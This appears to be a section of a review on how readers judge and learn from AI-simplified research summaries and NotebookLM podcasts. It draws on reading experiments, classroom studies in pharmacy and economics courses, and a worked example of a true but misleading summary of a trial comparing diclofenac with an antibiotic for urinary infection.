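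Readers generally like simplified text. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, asked people from other sciences to compare summaries of computer science papers with versions simplified by GPT-4o mini. Readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements, but Im and Färber did not test what the readers had learned.

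Without AI, many papers would have no plain-language summary. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which medical writers spent more than 165 minutes on average writing one by hand, and AI cut the drafting time by over 40%. AI text doesn't always sound more certain than human text. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that AI-written explanations scored slightly but significantly lower for certainty than human-written ones, though they were harder to read.

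### Who benefits and what readers skip

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) found that the simplest text isn't best for everyone. It reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, using summaries of ten papers that had been popular on Reddit. Each summary had three versions, ranging from sentences taken almost directly from the paper to very plain language. A science writer prepared the simpler versions for the first experiment, and a language model did so for the other two. A researcher checked the model's summaries and replaced the 14 out of 120 that were incorrect in the second experiment, so participants didn't see the errors that an ordinary user might.

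People who knew nothing about a topic gained the most confidence in their understanding from the plainest summaries. In the first experiment, their confidence was 1.16 points higher on a five-point scale than with the most technical version. August and colleagues didn't test their understanding, so this gain could reflect real learning, overconfidence or both.

Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to open, including one on the study's limitations. Readers who knew the topic well opened 0.68 fewer sections in the plainest version than in the most technical one. Across the three experiments, readers skipped the limitations section most often. It made up 25% of all skipped sections, compared with 20% if they had skipped all five equally often.

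This is more a reason to take care with layout than proof that plain language makes people ignore limitations. Skipping was rare in the first experiment, at about 0.11 of the five sections per summary. Only 26 of that experiment's 597 readings came from people who rated their familiarity at 4 out of 5, and none from people who chose 5. Familiar readers also skipped more of the plain summaries in the other two experiments, so the pattern may be real, but its size is uncertain. A limitation would be harder to miss if it were in the same sentence as the finding.

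### Whether readers discount AI text

Overstatement would matter less if people automatically distrusted AI lessons. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) cite several experiments in which people trusted a text or its author less after learning that AI was involved. Their own results are less clear. They showed machine-learning abstracts to 69 people with relevant expertise. Each was a paper's original abstract, an AI-edited version of it, or one that a model had written from the full paper.

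Half of the participants had to guess which type of abstract they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), close to the 33% expected by chance. They correctly identified only three of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts and mistook 20 for entirely human work.

The other half knew how each abstract had been written, and this didn't make them distrustful. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave AI-edited abstracts an average trust score of 0.83, originals 0.78 and fully AI-written abstracts 0.54. The fully AI-written abstracts scored almost the same when readers didn't know their origin (0.51). The sample was small, so these averages are imprecise. Most participants also knew a good deal about language models, and students who choose to use an AI lesson may be more or less trusting than they were.

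Even strong distrust of AI would solve only part of the problem. Someone who discounts all AI lessons equally may avoid being overconfident on average but still can't tell strong findings from weak ones, like the reader in the example who believes every finding at 60%. It would be more useful to distrust some lessons more than others, but readers need hedges and details to do that, and rewriting can remove them.

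### No measurements over time

None of these experiments followed readers' calibration over weeks or months. In SPIIN and the news trials, each person read a single text and gave an immediate opinion. Steyvers and colleagues had each participant judge the AI's answers to about 40 questions, but didn't follow up on what people came to believe.

Regular use could strengthen or weaken the effect. People who catch a chatbot exaggerating may become more careful, while those who find it reliable on simple facts may also trust its claims about research. Experience corrects overconfidence only when people find out they were wrong, and students rarely learn whether a study in a lesson has held up. A quiz made from the same abstract as the lesson may even confirm the mistake.

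## Classroom studies of AI-made study material

Studies in real courses reflect how students use AI-made material more closely than short reading experiments do. Students in these studies mostly thought the material was accurate, and two university courses that used it had better exam results than comparison groups. But the material came from full papers or course documents, and staff had usually reviewed it first. None of the studies tested whether students could judge how strong a research finding was.

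### Pharmacy students who had already read the trials

In *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked 230 pharmacy students at the University of Florida to appraise podcasts about trials they had already studied. In August 2024, the students read three randomised trials on urinary tract infections and presented their assigned articles to a small group, where a facilitator made sure they had understood them. They then listened to a short NotebookLM podcast about their trial. Staff had made the podcasts from the full articles, without special instructions, and reviewed them before release.

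Each student wrote a discussion post on whether the podcast was accurate, whether it was misleading in any way, and whether it left out anything important. Three academics sorted the answers into yes, no and neutral. Most students (73%) called the podcast accurate, and 4% called it inaccurate. But 32% found it misleading, and 77% said it left out important information.

| Trial behind the podcast | Accurate | Misleading | Left out important points |
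|---|---|---|---|
| D-mannose, a food supplement, to prevent infections | 76 of 95 (80%) | 18 of 89 (20%) | 65 of 91 (71%) |
| Three antibiotics for resistant infections | 59 of 85 (69%) | 30 of 82 (37%) | 64 of 81 (79%) |
| An anti-inflammatory painkiller instead of an antibiotic | 34 of 50 (68%) | 22 of 46 (48%) | 39 of 46 (85%) |

Seventy students found their podcast misleading, but only nine called theirs inaccurate. At least 61 therefore found it misleading without calling it inaccurate, so many students evidently distinguished between the two.

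Nobody checked whether the students were right. They were new to appraising research and were likely to answer yes to the question about missing information, since any short summary of a trial leaves something out. Differences between the podcasts are also hard to interpret because each trial had only one. Shoulders and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and suggest that students' existing knowledge of how to treat urinary infections may have influenced their answers.

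Despite their criticisms, 55% of the students said they would make an AI podcast to prepare for a similar class. One wrote that it would help them "grasp the bigger picture and feel more confident". Most people who make such a podcast won't have studied the paper first, so they will be less able to notice what is missing.

### How accurate sentences can mislead

A summary can be accurate sentence by sentence and still give the wrong impression, as with the trial whose podcast students most often called misleading. *Symptomatic treatment of uncomplicated lower urinary tract infections in the ambulatory setting* (Kronenberg, Bütikofer and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the painkiller diclofenac was non-inferior to the antibiotic norfloxacin in 253 women. If it was, doctors could prescribe fewer antibiotics.

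| Result | Diclofenac | Norfloxacin |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms gone by day 3 (primary outcome) | 54% | 80% |
| Median time until symptoms went | 4 days | 2 days |
| Used any antibiotic within 30 days | 62% | 98% |
| Diagnosed with a kidney infection | 6 women | None |

The following summary is an invented example, not part of the podcast:

> More than half of the women who took diclofenac were free of symptoms by day three. Almost four in ten avoided antibiotics for a month. This matters because overusing antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria.

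All three sentences are true, but a listener would probably conclude that diclofenac is a good substitute. The trial found that it was inferior and likely to increase the risk of kidney infection. The summary misleads by leaving out results, and a faithfulness score doesn't measure omissions.

The statistics are also easy to misread. Kronenberg and colleagues found that the recovery rate was 27 percentage points lower on diclofenac (95% confidence interval 15 to 38), and they report a p-value of .98 for non-inferiority. Unlike an ordinary comparison, a non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, so a large p-value means the data give no reason to drop that assumption. A podcast host who took .98 to mean "no difference" would misreport the result.

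Shoulders and colleagues don't report what students found misleading in this podcast, so the podcast may not have made either mistake. But a summary has more chances to mislead when a trial finds benefit on one outcome and harm on others than when the result is simple. In the supplement trial, 51.0% of women taking D-mannose and 55.7% of those taking a placebo sought medical care for another infection. In *d-Mannose for Prevention of Recurrent Urinary Tract Infection Among Women*, Hayward, Mort and colleagues (2024) concluded that doctors should not recommend D-mannose. That conclusion is easier to convey, which may be why fewer students found the podcast about this trial misleading.

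A short summary can still be balanced. NIHR Evidence, from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, published a plain-language summary of the painkiller trial titled *Prescribing anti-inflammatories for urine infection reduces antibiotic use but increases complication risk*. The title alone gives both the main benefit and the main harm.

### What authors and doctors noticed

Authors are well placed to notice when a podcast misrepresents their own paper. Desmedt, Budts and colleagues had authors listen to NotebookLM podcasts about their own papers, ten in all, from a nursing journal (European Society of Cardiology, 2025, press release). The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that AI had made the podcasts, and five were surprised to learn it.

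Most of the authors considered the podcasts reliable, but some noticed inaccuracies, missing context, misused medical terms, and hype such as "amazing" and "groundbreaking". Every author thought the podcasts would suit patients and the general public best, although these listeners would be the least likely to notice such problems. Authors are also poor judges of whether podcasts repeat spin, because they are unlikely to object when the overstatement is their own.

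In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues (2026) tested two Japanese podcasts for doctors who teach. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn one article on medical teaching into a fictional listener's letter and another into a fable. NotebookLM then made the podcasts from these texts and the original articles. Three specialists in medical education and three ordinary clinicians who supervise trainees rated the podcasts.

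All three clinicians gave both podcasts the top score for usefulness. The specialists' scores were slightly lower, and they warned that the content might seem oversimplified to people who know the field. None of the seven rating criteria covered accuracy, so the study shows that these doctors liked the format but doesn't show whether the content was correct. The raters may not have been independent, since the paper lists three of its four authors as evaluators of the content.

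The podcasts did worst on explaining how anyone had reviewed them, with 11 of the 12 ratings at 0 or 1 out of 3. Yasuhara and colleagues propose human checks at three stages:

1. After the model writes the supplementary text, a teacher compares it with the source.
2. After NotebookLM makes the audio, a teacher listens for mispronunciations and overgeneralised claims.
3. Before release, another specialist reviews the finished podcast.

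They also want a notice saying that AI made the podcast and directing listeners to the original article. They didn't measure how many errors these checks would catch.

### Exam results with checked material

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) is the most informative study of exam results. Its authors, from King's College London, studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK business school. The first half of the course covers microeconomics and the second half macroeconomics, and one exam gives 50 marks to each.

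In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used NotebookLM to make a ten-minute podcast, a set of common questions with answers, and a study guide with a quiz for each week's topic. The first drafts were usable but not good enough to release. A tutor the students knew compared everything with the course documents, checked the definitions, terminology, level of the examples and quiz answers, and regenerated weak sections. Students received the final versions with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The microeconomics half had no such material, and neither half had any the year before.

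| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics, average mark | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Microeconomics, average mark | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Macroeconomics, students below 30 marks | 20 of 85 | 9 of 85 | −11 |
| Microeconomics, students below 30 marks | 6 of 85 | 16 of 85 | +10 |

Dang and Nguyen estimated the effect by subtracting the change in microeconomics from the change in macroeconomics:

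effect = 0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks out of 50

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that marks in both halves would have changed by the same amount without the new material. Most of the 2.34 marks comes from the fall in microeconomics. The rise in macroeconomics was not statistically significant (p = .441), so the new material seems to have prevented a decline more than it improved marks.

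Most of the gain was in the lowest fifth of marks, where the estimated effect was 8.9 marks. This accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain (8.9 ÷ 5 ≈ 1.8). Marks in the top three-fifths barely changed. The fifths are based on marks in the exam itself, and each year had different students, so the study didn't identify weak students beforehand and follow their progress.

The average also depends heavily on a few low scorers. When Dang and Nguyen removed the eight lowest-scoring macroeconomics students from the earlier year, it fell to 1.41 marks and was no longer significant. The result was more stable for the share of students below 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second degree, which many UK employers ask for. That share fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to microeconomics, and by about 20 points without those eight students.

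### Who has to check the output

Dang and Nguyen explain the pattern with what they call judgement burden, the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. The burden depends on how much the output varies in quality and on who has to check it. Weaker students are the least able to check it because they know less about the subject, so they should gain the most when a tutor checks it for them.

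As support, they cite an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received advice from an AI mentor. Strong performers did better and weak performers did worse. Both groups received similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it. A second example is weaker support. School students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse in a maths exam, but they could get answers without working through the problems, so they may have suffered from lack of practice more than from an inability to spot errors.

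Checking lessons about research is harder than checking the material in this course, which the tutor only had to compare with slides and readings. A tutor who only compared a lesson with its abstract would approve any spin the lesson had copied, and the label would add the tutor's authority to that spin.

Feedback from 36 students suggests that a label like this can strongly influence them. One had been listening for mistakes until she noticed the label, and said that afterwards "I relaxed and actually learned". Another said it made him "more critical, not less". Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can keep reassuring students after the checking behind it has become careless, and recommend recording who checked what and when.

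### Why the effect of checking is still unknown

The study can't isolate the effect of checking because no students received the same material unchecked. The students received tutor-approved podcasts, written explanations and quizzes all at once. The quizzes alone could explain some of the benefit, since trying to recall an answer improves memory more than rereading does. Extra material in a convenient format might also help weaker students even if no one had checked it.

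The estimate could also be wrong for other reasons. Dang and Nguyen had only one earlier year for comparison, so they couldn't test whether marks in the two halves normally move together. The two years also had different students and exams. However, the same examiner drafted both exams at the same time, before the AI material existed, so nobody adjusted the second exam to suit it.

Students may also have shifted revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics because macroeconomics had new material. That would produce a gap between the halves of the exam without any overall gain in learning. The average for the whole exam did not rise between the first year (70.0 out of 100) and the second (69.1).

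Dang and Nguyen argue that a shift in revision time should have affected students at every level, not mainly those with low marks. But students with little time to revise would have faced the sharpest trade-off, and the number of low microeconomics marks rose from 6 to 16. They also note that students' marks in the two halves became more closely related, when a shift should have made them less so. The increase wasn't significant (p = .135), and they accept that they can't rule out a shift in effort.

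### A larger gain in an American business course

Rezvani (2026) reported a much larger gain from NotebookLM podcasts in a US course on management information systems. According to Dang and Nguyen, exam scores were about three points higher on a 15-point scale in the semester with podcasts and study guides than in the one without them. That is about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 to 0.40 in the economics course.

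Much of that difference may come from the study design. Rezvani compared two semesters and had no group without podcasts in the second, so the estimate includes the effect of any other difference between the semesters. The same comparison in the economics course would show only the 0.73-mark rise in macroeconomics, about 0.1 standard deviations. The American exams also counted for only 12% of the final grade, and the students had more room to improve, averaging 62% in the comparison semester.

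Rezvani also found that students who opened the podcasts more often did better. This doesn't show the podcasts helped, because keen students may both click more and learn more. In *Why AI Learning Tools Fail Without Instructional Scaffolding*, the education blogger ammaramerhbi notes that the system recorded when a student pressed play, not whether they listened. Students mostly opened the podcasts to answer open-ended questions in the study guides, so the questions may have produced much of the learning.

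### What the courses did not test

None of these courses used an abstract as the only source. The pharmacy podcasts came from full articles, and the economics material came from slides and readings. *PAIGE*, an experiment with 180 American college students, used textbook chapters and found that podcasts tailored to the individual student improved learning in some subjects. A podcast made from an abstract alone would depend more on what the model adds.

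Staff in other studies also commonly checked material before releasing it. In *AI-Generated Podcasts as a Supplemental Pharmacology Learning Tool*, staff edited each podcast for accuracy. In *Ears for examinations*, two senior academics had to approve scripts that people had prepared with some help from language models. This is responsible teaching, but the results may not apply to a student who makes a podcast alone and listens to it straight away.

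The tests measured knowledge of the course. In *A Randomised Educational Study Comparing Reading and Podcast Based Learning* (2026), for example, 122 nursing students in Malta learned about preventing heart disease from a podcast or a written transcript, then took a 50-question test. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them (p = .081). A student could do well on such a test without knowing which recommendations had strong evidence, and none of the studies measured calibration.

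*Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles* is a protocol for a study of resident physicians learning from AI-generated podcasts about medical articles. It is more relevant to what people learn from AI lessons about research, but it has no results.

### Using AI material as an object of criticism

The economics course suggests that teachers can find time to check the AI-made material they issue. The tutor estimated that making and checking each week's set took about 30 minutes, or 2.5 hours over five weeks. A lesson about a research paper would probably take longer, because the checker has to read the paper and compare the lesson with its primary outcome, harms, limitations and wording.

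Students don't always use the podcasts they are given. More than 80% of the economics students opened each podcast. In the pharmacology course, only 25 of 175 students downloaded a podcast on Parkinson's disease, while 168 downloaded the lecture slides. Rezvani's results suggest that having to answer questions gives students a reason to listen.

The pharmacy course took a different approach and gave students AI material to criticise. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews 70 studies of language models in education and lists over-reliance among the main risks. Finding faults in AI material could counteract over-reliance, though Shoulders and colleagues didn't test whether their exercise did.

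Shoulders and colleagues withheld the podcast until students had appraised the trial themselves and received feedback, so that listening couldn't replace reading the paper. The students could then compare the podcast with a paper they understood.

A teacher could make the exercise more demanding by marking students' criticisms against a prepared list of the podcast's real faults, including important omissions. Students who object to everything would then do no better than those who accept everything. For the painkiller trial, students could find a sentence that is true but misleading and add the missing result. "More than half of the women who took diclofenac were free of symptoms by day three" would become "54% of the women who took diclofenac were free of symptoms by day three, compared with 80% of those who took the antibiotic".
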